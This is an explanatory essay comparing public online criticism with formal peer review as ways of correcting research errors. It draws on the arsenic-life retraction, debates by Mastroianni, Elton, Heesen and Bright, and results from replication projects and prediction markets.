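# Whether fast public criticism corrects research errors better than slow formal review

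## How each model is supposed to correct an error

Research papers contain mistakes, such as a contaminated sample, a slip in the algebra or a conclusion that the data do not support. Researchers have two main ways of catching them. In formal review, which most people call peer review, an editor at a journal or conference picks a few experts, called referees, to read the paper in confidence. The editor then decides whether to publish it. In public criticism, anyone may object on a blog, a forum, social media or a comment site without an editor's permission. Critics often respond to a preprint, a paper that its authors put online before formal review or without it, but they can also criticise a paper that a journal has already published.

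### A short history of refereeing

Formal review began in the nineteenth century, according to the historian Melinda Baldwin's *Peer Review* (2020). A popular story credits its invention to Henry Oldenburg, who started the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* in 1665, but Baldwin traces that story to a 1971 sociology paper that misunderstood or misdated some of his letters. In 1831 the English polymath William Whewell proposed that the Royal Society send each submission to two Fellows and print their signed report. Whewell and the mathematician John Lubbock took the first paper, disagreed vehemently about it, and struggled to write a report both would sign. The Society kept the written reports but made them confidential, so authors never learned who had read their work or what the readers thought of it. At mid-century, referees were expected to warn the editor of anything embarrassing,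 but not necessarily to judge whether the findings were true.

Until the Second World War a journal could do without referees and lose no standing. Albert Einstein took a paper away from *Physical Review* in 1936 because its editor had shown the manuscript to an anonymous expert. Burnham (1990), in *The evolution of editorial peer review*, also finds that the practice became general only some time after the war. Government money then produced more papers than editors could read, and in the 1950s the overworked editorial board of *Science* began sending manuscripts out. In the 1970s members of the US Congress attacked federal research grants as frivolous, and scientists defended review by colleagues as indispensable to science itself, an episode at the centre of Baldwin's book *In Referees We Trust?* (2026). So peer review became universal only after the 1960s, and by the 1990s few journals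 anywhere held out. (The psychologist Adam Mastroianni, in Experimental History's *The rise and fall of peer review*, calls the whole period a failed experiment.)

Some fields have since moved partly back. In parts of mathematics and physics, researchers upload papers to arXiv, an online archive of preprints, and colleagues treat them as published for most purposes. In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021), the philosophers Heesen and Bright describe journal review in these fields as almost an afterthought. They would like every discipline to publish first and review later. On the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, authors post without referees.

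### Filtering, improving and correcting

People expect three things of referees and tend to conflate them when arguing about peer review. The first is filtering, or deciding what a journal will print. The second is improving a paper before it appears. The third is correcting errors, which means finding what is wrong with a claim and getting people to stop relying on it.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) says in *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* that peer review helps editors choose suitable papers and often improves the quality of reporting. It acknowledges that the value of peer review is widely debated, and it does not promise that a reviewed paper is correct. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) lists correcting errors among the aims of peer review, but adds that researchers have no consensus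 on what peer review is for, which makes its success hard to judge.

A journal can be good at rejecting flawed papers without getting their errors corrected. Suppose a referee spots a fatal mistake and the editor rejects the paper. ICMJE asks editors to reject quickly so that the authors can try another journal. It also says that referees must not discuss the manuscript in public and should destroy their copies. The authors may fix the mistake. If they don't, the next journal's referees may well review the paper without knowing about it, and anyone who has already read the preprint isn't told.

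Whether fast public criticism deals with errors better than slow formal review is a question about the third job. A forum that filters nothing could still do that job better than formal review.

### The five steps of a correction

Getting from a wrong claim to a corrected one takes five steps:

1. Someone notices the error.
2. Someone publishes the objection, so that other people can read it.
3. The people involved settle who is right.
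4. Someone changes the record, by altering the paper or attaching a notice to it.
5. Readers stop relying on the claim.

A correction can stall at any step. Ioannidis (2012) warns in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* that self-correction, supposedly a hallmark of science, does not always happen by default.

### A wrong paper in formal review

One well-known paper went through both models. In December 2010, *Science* published a study of a bacterium from Mono Lake in California by Felisa Wolfe-Simon and eleven colleagues, some of them at NASA. All known life needs phosphorus, which forms part of the backbone of DNA. Wolfe-Simon's team reported that the bacterium could use arsenic instead when starved of phosphorus.

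In formal review, a manuscript first goes to an editor, who may reject it at once. Otherwise, the editor usually sends it to one to three referees with expertise related to the topic. They write reports, which may or may not recommend accepting or rejecting the paper. The authors may revise it, and the editor, who is free to ignore the referees, makes the final decision. According to Aczel and colleagues, the evaluation typically takes several months, and a full cycle of rejections and revisions can take years.

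An error does the least harm if it is caught before publication, when hardly anyone has relied on the claim yet. The review process failed to do this with the arsenic paper. Retraction Watch reports in *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts 'arsenic life' paper* (2025) that the journal's current editors admit its peer review and editorial decisions led it to publish "seriously flawed content".

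After publication, a critic who stays inside the formal system writes to the journal. ICMJE's guidance on letters, *Correspondence*, tells journals to give readers a way to submit criticism and tells authors to answer substantial points. It also lets editors reject letters they find uninteresting or unconvincing, and set a time limit on the debate. The Council of Science Editors, in its magazine *Science Editor*, wants journals to publish a comment and the authors' reply together. That is fair to the authors, but readers don't see the objection until the reply is ready. *Science* published eight "technical comments" on the arsenic paper, with the authors' response, six months after the original.

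If the editor accepts that a paper contains an error, the remedy depends on how serious the error is. For an error of fact, ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control* prescribes a correction notice and a new, dated version of the article, with the old versions kept in an archive. An error that invalidates the conclusions may call for a retraction, a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors, defines retraction similarly, in wording that the publisher MDPI quotes in *Amending the Scientific Record*. If the mistake was honest and the underlying science looks sound, the journal can retract the paper and republish a corrected version.

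COPE's current guidelines, which Retraction Watch describes in *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, call for journals to publish a retraction as soon as possible once the editor is convinced it is warranted, but they set no deadline. If an inquiry into a credible concern will take several months, COPE recommends an expression of concern to warn readers in the meantime.

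ICMJE does not count "matters of debate" as errors and directs them to the letters page, so whether a criticism leads to a correction depends a good deal on how the editor classifies it. Two papers in 2012 described failed attempts to reproduce the arsenic finding, but *Science* did not retract the article. At the time, it reserved retraction for data manipulation or problems that the authors themselves reported. It retracted the article in July 2025 under a broader standard, which covers any paper whose experiments do not support its key conclusions.

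Most of the authors object and stand by their data. One of them, Ariel Anbar, says that they addressed the charge of contamination in 2011 and that the remaining dispute is about interpretation. Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* when the paper came out, answers that they have had many years to do the obvious experiments and asks why they did not. Alberts has the stronger argument, because testing a cleaner sample could largely settle whether arsenic is part of the DNA molecule.

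### The same paper in public criticism

Rosie Redfield, a microbiologist at the University of British Columbia, responded on her research blog, RRResearch, instead of waiting for a journal to publish a letter. She posted *Arsenic-associated bacteria (NASA's claims)* on 4 December 2010, two days after publication.

One of Redfield's main objections was a calculation that any reader could check. The growth medium was supposed to lack phosphate, but its ingredients were contaminated with about 3.1 micromoles per litre, or 1.9 × 10¹⁵ atoms of phosphorus per millilitre. Redfield estimated that a starved cell needs about 2 × 10⁷ atoms, so the contamination alone could support some 9.5 × 10⁷ cells per millilitre. The researchers had seen only 2 to 3 × 10⁷, so the bacteria had enough phosphorus to live without using arsenic in its place. She also saw no sign in the methods that the researchers had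 washed the DNA before measuring it. If they hadn't, the arsenic they detected could have come from the surrounding liquid.

Redfield's readers then criticized her own analysis. One said they had stopped reading at a grammatical mistake, but others raised scientific points. An anonymous commenter pointed out that a population growing by 10% a day doubles in about seven days, not the ten she had written, and she changed the figure and credited the commenter. She also restored a missing decimal point in her phosphorus calculation. Another reader doubted that water-soluble molecules would end up in the layer of liquid where she had placed them, and she explained why they do. A third suggested an old molecular biology test, spinning the DNA in a density gradient, where DNA containing arsenic should settle in a different place because it is denser.

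Public criticism starts with a post, followed by comments, a reply from the author, and perhaps an edit. Only the post is certain to happen. According to a *News & Views item* (2010), Wolfe-Simon at first declined to engage with the bloggers, saying that "any discourse will have to be peer-reviewed", a stance the microbiologist Jonathan Eisen called "ludicrous". The authors released a response within about two weeks of publication, which Redfield also criticized in detail on her blog.

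### Which steps go faster

Public criticism can be faster at some steps of correcting an error and not at others. In the arsenic case it was far ahead on the first two steps, noticing the problems and publishing them. Redfield had done both within two days, while *Science* took six months to print its comments. Two days is probably not typical, because NASA had advertised the paper with a press conference about the search for extraterrestrial life, and few papers get an audience like that.

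Public criticism lost most of its lead at the third step, because commenting could not establish what the DNA contained. Somebody had to get hold of the bacterium and grow it. In mid-December 2010, when criticism was already widespread, AFP's *NASAs arsenic eating life form gets a second look* (2010) reported that a resolution might be months or years away because scientists were still waiting for samples. Redfield ran a replication herself. When it failed, she used both systems at once, submitting the manuscript to *Science* and arranging to put it on arXiv from 1 February 2012. The preprint spared readers the wait for peer review, but it could not shorten the laboratory work.

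Only *Science* could change the record, and it took more than fourteen years to do so. A *New York Times* reporter prompted the retraction by contacting the journal about Wolfe-Simon, who had left science after intense online criticism. The editors could have left the paper uncorrected, because ICMJE's guidance allows an editor to decide that a paper more than about ten years old does not warrant correction. When asked whether *Science* would now review its other papers that had drawn technical comments, its editor in chief, Holden Thorp, said there were no plans to.

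If the arsenic paper had been only a preprint or a forum post, its authors could have changed it in an afternoon. But they still think they were right, and no editor would have had the power to overrule them.

The date of the last step is the hardest to establish. Retraction Watch counts 326 citations of the arsenic paper, but that includes the eight technical comments, and people can cite a claim without believing it. Many biologists had probably dismissed the finding by early 2011, long before any retraction notice. But the notice lists media inquiries as a sign that the paper was still part of scientific discussion in 2025.

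## The argument that peer review is a failed experiment

Mastroianni published his essay in December 2022 on his blog, Experimental History. He treats the spread of peer review since about 1960 as an enormous experiment. Its hypothesis was that science would be better off if someone checked every paper and rejected the bad ones, and he thinks the hypothesis failed. He argues that peer review takes a great deal of work, has not visibly improved science, and misses errors and fraud, and that even the scientists who run it lack confidence in it. He adds that a weak check is worse than none, and that science can withstand bad work getting through.

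### The cost and the missing benefit

Mastroianni cites an estimate that scientists collectively spend 15,000 years reviewing papers every year. Review also delays publication, and universities pay millions for access to journals that pay neither authors nor referees. He compares this to donating $100 million to a school system. The donor would be right to be upset if nobody could say a few years later whether the money had helped.

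The total of 15,000 years sounds less alarming when divided by the number of articles published. Mastroianni puts the world's output at about 4.7 million articles a year, so reviewing takes roughly 6 to 28 hours per published article, depending on whether a "year" means working hours or every hour on the calendar. A study can easily take months, so a check that takes a day or so can be worth doing even if it doesn't transform science.

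Mastroianni's evidence that peer review has done no good comes from broad trends. Research productivity has been flat or falling for decades in many fields, and many published findings do not replicate. When scientists compare Nobel-winning discoveries, they rate those made before peer review became standard as highly as later ones, or higher. But Mastroianni admits that his "experiment" had no control group, that a lot else has changed since the Second World War, and that "it's all confounded". Productivity might have fallen faster without referees, and a modest benefit would never show up in trends like these. The trends support his more cautious statement that nobody knows whether peer review helped, but they can't show that it failed.

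### What referees miss

More direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant errors in a manuscript and count how many the referees find. In the three experiments Mastroianni cites, referees caught between 25% and 30% of the major flaws.

He also argues that referees fail to catch fraud. If they caught it, he says, we would hear about professors losing their posts for submitting fake papers, but the stories always begin with a published paper and somebody who later noticed something odd. This inference is weak because refereeing is confidential, so the public would rarely hear about its successes. Dan Elton's *A Defense of Peer Review*, a reply that Asimov Press published in October 2024, makes the same point about errors in general.

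Mastroianni's conclusion about fraud is still probably right. Heesen and Bright found no consistent evidence that journals can weed out fraudulent results, and they report that referees avoid alleging fraud even when they suspect it. Referees also rarely look at the data, as Mastroianni says, and fraud is most likely to be there.

One of Mastroianni's anecdotes counts against his argument. An editor began asking authors for their raw data after they had submitted a paper, and half of them refused and withdrew. Mastroianni tells the story to show how bad things are behind the scenes, but it also shows that the editor kept doubtful papers out of the journal with a single extra request.

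### How scientists treat peer review

Mastroianni thinks scientists' behaviour shows that they don't take peer review seriously. After a rejection they usually send the same paper to another journal, a practice his undergraduate adviser compared to buying more lottery tickets. Most journals never publish the referees' reports, and hardly anyone asks to see them. Scientists also read preprints, and they decide whether a conference talk is interesting without waiting for peer review.

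The lottery comparison has some support. Elton lists studies in which two referees agreed 45% to 75% of the time on whether to accept a paper. Elton also cites a test at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which a second round of review gave the same decision for about 75% of papers. Two panels that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on about 62% of them, so 75% agreement is less impressive than it sounds.

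The rest of scientists' behaviour is harder to interpret. An expert may be able to judge a preprint in their own subfield without a referee but still want one for a paper in another subfield. Mastroianni himself says that hiring committees and funders act as if only peer-reviewed science exists, and those committees consist largely of scientists. In a 2008 survey that Elton cites, 90% of 3,040 scientists agreed that peer review had improved their work, so although they may have overstated its benefits, they didn't regard it as a mere formality.

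### Whether a weak check is worse than none

Mastroianni argues that poor peer review can be worse than none, because people trust what it approves. He compares it to the US Food and Drug Administration inspecting beef by having someone sniff it, then putting an official sticker on whatever smells fine. He also cites the paper that blamed vaccines for autism, which passed peer review at one of the world's most prestigious journals. The journal took twelve years to retract it.

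This argument works only if the sticker does more harm by misleading people than referees do good by catching flaws, and Mastroianni measures neither. It also fits badly with his previous point, because if scientists judge papers by their methods and results, the sticker wouldn't mislead them.

It could still fool everyone else. Heesen and Bright observe that journalists often treat peer review as both necessary and sufficient for taking a result seriously, and that people who want to mislead the public have exploited its prestige. *Putting Journal-based Peer Review in Its Place* adds that journals rarely prioritize checking accuracy and typically do not require authors to report enough detail for anyone to check it. So the peer-reviewed label does imply more checking than journals usually do, but the obvious remedy is to change the label. Mastroianni suggests, half in jest, that journals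 stamp each paper with a warning that nobody has really checked whether it is true. That would address the false confidence while still letting referees catch the errors they catch now.

### Strong links and weak links

Mastroianni's most basic premise is that science is a strong-link problem, meaning that the outcome depends on the best contributions. Newton's laws survived and his recipe for the philosopher's stone did not, without a referee having to suppress it. Music is also a strong-link problem, because people play the songs they like and ignore the rest. Food safety, by contrast, is a weak-link problem, where the outcome depends on the worst contributions, since a single poisonous product can kill you however good the others are.

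He develops the idea in *Science is a strong-link problem*, published in Experimental History. He argues that gatekeeping suits weak-link problems because it removes the worst work, but does damage in strong-link problems because it can remove the best work too. Referees, he says, are less likely to approve papers that are novel, risky or interdisciplinary. He also dismisses the big replication projects, reasoning that if most studies do not matter, it hardly matters how many of them replicate.

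Much of the essay depends on this premise, which implies that even perfect error detection would be worth little. Without it, the low detection rates might just be a reason to check papers more carefully. The premise also means that Mastroianni is not really arguing that public criticism corrects errors faster than journals do. He expects bad ideas to fade because they are less useful. He admits that this can take longer than a human lifetime, and that in the meantime frauds mislead people and weak ideas use up money, which are harms that faster correction would reduce.

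His vaccine example is awkward here, because one bad paper did great harm however good the best vaccine research was. A commenter on Experimental History used the same case to argue that publication is mostly a weak-link problem and that only funding is a strong-link one. The reply was that understanding the world is a strong-link problem, while getting everyone to believe the right things is a weak-link problem and perhaps counts as "science communication". That distinction is useful, but it doesn't save the premise, because bad papers mislead scientists as well as the public. Elton cites fraud in Alzheimer's research that sent hundreds of millions of dollars and years of work in unproductive directions.

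Another reader, who uses research papers at work, proposed a third category of "average level problems", where ordinary studies need to be reasonably good. An example in Mastroianni's own essay suggests a better answer. A patient with a wart only needs to avoid a terrible doctor, while a patient with a terminal disease needs a brilliant one, so medicine is a weak-link problem for the first and a strong-link problem for the second. Science seems to be similar, because a theorist can wait for a bad idea to die out but a parent deciding about a vaccine this week can't.

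### One uploaded paper

Mastroianni offers his own work as a sign of what could replace journals. A month before the essay, he uploaded a psychology paper written in plain language with jokes, along with its data and code. Thousands of people found it, strangers emailed him thoughtful reviews, and it got more views than his last paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

Elton first attributed the paper's attention to Mastroianni's large following. Mastroianni corrected him, explaining that a Twitter bot that posts every new paper on the archive PsyArXiv had brought in thousands of readers overnight, before Mastroianni mentioned the paper on his blog. His following probably still helped the discussion once he posted there. Elton's other objection still holds. The paper was about an accessible topic in human psychology, and a paper on a new quantum material would struggle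 to attract as many readers.

Elton also estimates that only 5% to 10% of the 100-odd comments on the blog version contained criticism or potentially useful feedback. That is still about five to ten useful comments, compared with the one to three reports a journal normally collects, though a referee's report is usually much longer than a comment. Mastroianni says he got more useful criticism on this paper than on anything else he has published. However, this is only one paper, and people whose uploads nobody read are unlikely to write essays about the experience.

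### The case for keeping referees

Elton, a scientist at the US National Institutes of Health with 42 peer-reviewed articles, concedes that the detection rates are uninspiring and that the lack of research on peer review is "galling". He replies that referees do other useful things.

His best evidence concerns how papers improve before publication. In a 1994 study at the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, manuscripts improved on 34 of 35 quality measures between submission and publication. The biggest gains included the discussion of a study's limitations and the use of confidence intervals, which show how uncertain a result is. These changes help with correction because readers can spot a weak claim more easily when the authors have had to acknowledge its problems, although a paper that reports its uncertainties properly can still be wrong.

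Elton also argues that experts save their colleagues from pursuing exciting but false claims. In 2023 researchers posted preprints about LK-99, a material they said was a superconductor at room temperature. Elton says experts dismissed it almost at once, but laboratories stopped other work to make samples, and theorists published explanations of how it might work. He gives similar examples from physics, including the 2011 report of neutrinos travelling faster than light, which led to hundreds of theoretical papers and about twenty follow-up experiments before the researchers traced the result to a loose cable.

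These cases show that public criticism can fail at the last step, since people went on working on LK-99 after specialists had explained what was wrong with it. The cases are weaker evidence that referees would have helped. A referee could not have seen the loose cable by reading the manuscript, and all of Elton's recent examples went from announcement to debunking in under two years, far faster than the arsenic paper did. Elton concedes in a footnote that open systems may disprove faulty findings more quickly.

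His point about new researchers is more persuasive. A journal requires at least two experts to read a stranger's work, but nobody has to read a paper that is simply uploaded. Under either model, an error will go uncorrected if no competent person reads the paper.

Elton would therefore add to peer review instead of removing it. He wants more journals to employ statisticians as referees, enforce reporting checklists and run software that detects impossible statistics. The *Journal of Cell Biology* already screens images for manipulation. Mastroianni thinks reforms can bring only marginal improvements, and Elton agrees that training referees, paying them or publishing their reports has had no large effect.

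### Mastroianni's answer to his critics

Two weeks after the essay, Mastroianni answered his critics in Experimental History's *The dance of the naked emperors*, describing his case as one against "scientific monoculture". He argues that universal peer review is new, that it does not seem to achieve its goals, and that people should try other things, while those who find it helpful should carry on. He later told Elton that he objects to any universal system and had never wanted everyone to switch to uploading PDFs.

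This position is different from the original one and much easier to defend. If peer review is worse than nothing, it is odd to tell people who like it to keep using it.

Some critics feared a flood of bad papers. Mastroianni replies that scientists would stop churning out papers if publication alone earned no credit. If the Nobel committee let everyone print prize certificates at home, he argues, nobody would bother to print thousands, because the certificates would be worthless. This is a good reply as long as employers stop counting papers, but he can't make them stop by uploading his own papers.

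He tells another critic, who expected papers on creationism without peer review, that creationists already have a peer-reviewed journal and lose because their arguments are worse. He says truth should be able to beat falsehood in a fair fight. Creationism is an easy test, though, because biologists have had more than a century to prepare. Readers have much less to go on when a new paper contains a subtle statistical mistake.

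The most awkward comment for Mastroianni was that unmoderated open platforms, such as the archive viXra, already exist and have not produced better science. He argues that people rarely use the freedom these platforms offer, because most who upload a paper still write it for a journal. He may be right, but that would mean the alternative he recommends has hardly been tested.

### Publishing first and reviewing later

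Heesen and Bright make a more careful case. They judge every change only by whether it helps scientists produce more knowledge in less time. Under their proposal, authors publish a paper by putting it in an online archive when they think it is ready, and they can post new versions in response to comments. Journals then choose from these papers and issue curated collections, using referees much as they do now.

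They go through twelve effects of the change and sort them by what the evidence supports.

| Effect of abolishing review before publication | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing results | Benefit | Other scientists can use a result without waiting for referees |
| Scientists' time | Benefit | Scientists choose what to review |
| Gender gap in publications | Benefit | Women no longer face biased referees, or write with them in mind |
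| Library budgets | Benefit | Running an archive costs about $10 per paper |
| Careers | Benefit | Citations and prizes count for more, journal names for less |
| Power of editors | Benefit | The wider field judges each paper |
| Sorting good work from bad | Neutral | Referees disagree too much to do it reliably |
| Detecting misconduct | Neutral | Referees rarely detect it now |
| Following fashions | Neutral | Scientists would still want their colleagues' attention |
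| Other effects of seeking credit | Neutral | These depend on lasting recognition, not on acceptance by a journal |
| Assurance for outsiders | Unknown | Nobody knows what journalists would rely on instead |
| Advantage of famous authors | Unknown | Prestige may count for more before publication or after it |

Earlier sharing is the most convincing of the benefits, because it removes a delay without taking time away from research. The argument about scientists' time depends on scientists being the best judges of how to spend it, but if they choose for themselves, dull or obscure papers may go unread. Heesen and Bright admit that open-access publishing could save libraries much of the money anyway, and that the evidence of gender bias among referees is mixed.

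Heesen and Bright call this a weak dominance argument. In decision theory, one option weakly dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. Heesen and Bright apply the idea to standards of evaluation instead of situations. Their imagined table has one row for keeping peer review, one for abolishing it, and a column for each effect. The better option in a column gets a 1 and the other a 0. If the evidence favours neither, both get a 0. Every 1 is in the row for abolition, so abolition does at least as well as keeping peer review however much weight a reader gives each column.

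The argument is weakest where both systems score zero, because a pair of zeros can mean either that they do equally well or that nobody has found out. If abolition turned out to make famous authors much more dominant, keeping peer review would score a 1 in that column, and a reader who cared more about that than about the six benefits combined should prefer the present system. Heesen and Bright acknowledge this, claiming only that abolition looks better on present evidence and calling for research on the unknowns.

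### Rowbottom's objections

The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom replied in the same journal with *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022). He objects that Heesen and Bright ignore the knowledge that would be lost in the changeover itself. He also says they miss some ways review before publication may prevent bias, and some harms that may come from publishing more papers.

A dominance argument is unusually vulnerable to this kind of criticism, because a single overlooked consideration can defeat it. For example, scientists would have to spend time building a new system and learning to use it, which would take them away from research. The disruption would presumably end, while the delays of the present system recur with every paper, so the change could still be worthwhile. But anyone who gives this reply is weighing drawbacks against benefits, which the dominance argument was supposed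 to make unnecessary.

Heesen and Bright had already considered an objection about bias, that anonymous review gives unknown authors a chance to be heard. They reply that referees may favour prestigious authors too, and that nobody has shown whether prestige helps more during review or after it. Anonymity also sometimes fails. Elton cites a 1985 study of a biomedical journal in which 34% of referees could identify an author or the authors' department. These points leave the objection unproven but do not refute it.

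The most practical problem with abolishing peer review is the number of papers. Heesen and Bright think almost anything can get through peer review eventually. If so, abolition might not add many papers, but readers would still have to choose among them. In a popular essay, they suggest a site where scientists comment and vote, as on Reddit, with separate scores from certified experts and from everyone else. They expect some such measure to be more reliable than a journal's prestige.

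Hugh Desmond (2024), in *Gatekeeping should be conserved in the open science era*, is sceptical of measures like this. He estimates that almost 9,000 articles came out a day in 2023, so readers need shortcuts, and these create hierarchies of their own. Citations often reflect an author's connections. The most-cited 1% of authors increased their share of all citations from 15% to 25% between 2000 and 2015, and Desmond attributes much of this to senior scientists putting their names on the work of growing teams. Search engines that learn from users' clicks can pick up those users' prejudices, and Google brings gatekeepers back by paying people to judge the quality of its results.

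Desmond is probably right that gatekeepers would return in some form, but Heesen and Bright's proposal already keeps some, since journals would still select papers. The rise in citation inequality also happened while peer review was nearly universal, so referees evidently did not prevent it. Finally, Desmond sets aside the effects on knowledge and asks only whether abolishing peer review would make science more democratic and inclusive.

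### Organised review without the gate

Mastroianni and the philosophers Heesen and Bright agree that peer review is slow and expensive and that outsiders trust it too much. Mastroianni is content for people to upload a paper and see who responds, while Heesen and Bright would keep journals and referees. They suggest that editors could seek reviews for new papers so that each one gets a minimum number of readers. Their argument doesn't depend on the premise that bad papers hardly matter, so someone who rejects Mastroianni's strong-link argument can still accept it.

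Neither argument is mainly about correcting errors, and neither is the wider debate. *Neil Levy's Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review* (Habgood-Coote, 2025), a review of a book on philosophy publishing, lists six functions that people expect of a publication system: communication, directing attention, giving credit, filtering, editing and keeping a record. The list does not include correcting claims after publication.

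Some researchers already use MetaROR, a platform for research about research, which organises open reviews of papers after they appear online. One author wrote in Upstream's *response to reviewers* that MetaROR's reviews were among the best-reasoned they had received in 20 years. MetaROR also assessed *Evolution of Peer Review in Scientific Communication*, a paper that favours this model, and called its argument "under-developed". Readers can see this assessment on the same page as the abstract.

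Referees would lose some leverage, however. At present, an author usually has to address their objections to get published. Heesen and Bright would remove that obligation, which they consider an advantage because authors could decide for themselves which criticism deserves a response. But an author who was wrong and stubborn could then leave the paper unchanged, and the most a journal could do would be to refuse to include it in a collection.

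## What the replication crisis shows about each model

Mastroianni counts the replication crisis as evidence against peer review. Since about 2011, researchers have found that many published results fail when somebody repeats the study, and referees had approved nearly all of them. It is less clear how much the referees are to blame, or whether critics outside the journals would have done better.

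### What happened when researchers repeated the studies

A replication tests the same claim on new data. Most projects call it a success if the new result points in the same direction as the original and is statistically significant. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05).

The first large replication project began in November 2011, when volunteers started repeating 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. They used the original materials where they could and showed their plans to the original authors first. The Open Science Collaboration's 2015 paper, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, reported that 97% of the original studies had found a significant result, but only 36% of the replications did.

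A replication can miss a real effect if it has too few participants, especially when the original study exaggerated the effect. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) guarded against this. If an experiment failed to replicate at first, they collected more data until they had a 90% chance of detecting an effect half the original size. Eight of the 21 experiments still failed, although they came from two of the most prestigious journals in science.

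The largest project so far is SCORE, which the US defence research agency DARPA funded from 2019. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports its replications of 164 papers from fields including economics, education and political science. No field did clearly better than the others.

In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 online experiments from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Outside the social sciences, 56 laboratories in the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative repeated common biomedical experiments on rodents and cells.

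| Project | Original studies | Number repeated | Replicated | Size of effect compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | Psychology, 2008 | 100 | 36% | About half |
| Camerer and colleagues | *Nature* and *Science*, 2010–2015 | 21 | 62% | About half |
| Holzmeister and colleagues | Online experiments in PNAS, 2015–2018 | 26 | 54% | 45% |
| Tyner and colleagues | Social science, 54 journals, 2009–2018 | 164 | 49% | About 40% |
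| Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative | Biomedicine, 1998–2017 | 45 | 20% | About a tenth |

The Brazilian figure probably overstates the problem, because some of the replications were too small to be reliable. The rate rises to 26% if only the adequately sized ones count, and in 42% of the experiments at least half of the laboratories involved thought they had reproduced the original. After posting a first version of its results, the team also found that its checks had missed errors in compiling the data, and it had to revise the data for 26 replications.

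The other rates also depend on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got success rates from 29% to 75%. The highest came from pooling the old and new data, which retains any exaggeration in the original results. I would not put much weight on the exact rates, but shrinking effects appear in every project.

### What the rates say about referees

With a 49% replication rate, the share of papers that are wrong could still be higher or lower than 51%. A replication can fail by bad luck or because the new setting differs in an important way. The SCORE researchers also chose only positive results to repeat, and these include a disproportionate share of lucky ones, so the researchers expected some decline. But a flawed experiment can replicate if the second team repeats the flaw.

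Even where the original result was a fluke, the referees may have had no way to tell. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of which are true, and their studies are large enough to detect half of the true ones. They will get 50 correct positive results and about 45 false ones, because 5% of the 900 false hypotheses will pass the significance test by chance. If journals publish only the positive results, nearly half of the published findings will be false, although nobody has cheated and no manuscript contains a mistake. The numbers are invented, but Ioannidis made essentially this argument in 2005.

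Referees don't rerun experiments, so they can't separate the 50 from the 45. But they and the editors control the other part of the problem, the preference for positive results. About 90% of the claims that Tyner and colleagues found in a sample of 200 SCORE papers were statistically significant. Authors who know that editors want positive results have an incentive to try several analyses and report only the one that worked, so the referee doesn't see the others.

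Journals have also been reluctant to publish replications. The Open Science Collaboration complained that reviewers and editors may dismiss a new test of an old idea as unoriginal. The New York Times (2026) reported that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell recently repeated the work in an AI paper and failed to match its results, and a journal rejected her manuscript for lack of novelty. She had noticed a problem and tested it, but formal review kept her objection out of the journal.

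Some errors would be much easier to catch than a statistical fluke. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), SCORE researchers could get the data for only 24% of 600 papers. They reran the analysis for 143 papers and got at least approximately the published answer for 74% of them. That share was 91% when the authors had shared both data and code, and 38% when the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. An editor could require the data and code and have someone rerun the analysis before publication. The papers came out no later than 2018, and many journals have tightened their rules since then, so newer work may do better.

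None of this shows whether peer review makes papers more or less reliable. Testing that would require replicating a matching sample of papers that no referee had seen. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) describes the closest sample, a set of preprints about the social side of the pandemic. Researchers used SCORE's methods to replicate claims from 29 of them, and 19 (about 66%) held up.

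The rate for preprints is higher than the 49% for journal articles, which should worry anyone who thinks science depends on referees to keep out bad research. But a sample of 29 is small, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from just under 50% to about 80%. The topics also differed, and the authors were presumably still writing with journals in mind. The comparison gives no sign that preprints are much worse than journal articles, but it doesn't show that they are better.

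### What researchers could predict

Before many of these replications began, researchers bet on how they would turn out. In a typical prediction market, people trade contracts that pay one token if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 0.30 means, roughly, that traders put the chance of replication at 30%. The organisers usually survey the same people for their private estimates before trading starts.

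*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such exercises covering 103 findings, about half of which replicated. The markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly and the survey averages 66%, a difference that could be due to chance. The markets' predictions of failure were more reliable than their predictions of success. Only three of the 31 findings they predicted would fail replicated, but about a third of the other findings, which they predicted would replicate, failed.

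Holzmeister and colleagues used market prices to choose most of the studies they replicated. Their 162 traders priced 41 studies, and the researchers repeated the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12.

People can quickly judge whether a finding will replicate. In the pooled markets, 65% of the eventual improvement in accuracy came in the first hour of trading. SCORE asked for forecasts on 3,000 papers. One participant, who finished first in six of the ten market rounds, spent about two and a half minutes on each paper.

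So researchers apparently knew a good deal about which findings in their field were shaky, and journals had published those findings anyway. Some of the evidence was in the manuscripts. Gordon and colleagues found that results with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated about 74% of the time, while those with higher p-values replicated only 28% of the time. Any referee could therefore have predicted replication from the p-value alone and been right about 73% of the time, as often as the markets.

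The forecasts show that journals failed to collect useful information about how likely papers were to replicate, and perhaps that they didn't much want it. They don't show that referees are worse judges than traders, because editors ask referees whether a paper deserves publication, not how likely it is to replicate. Rejected papers may also have fared worse than published ones, but nobody knows.

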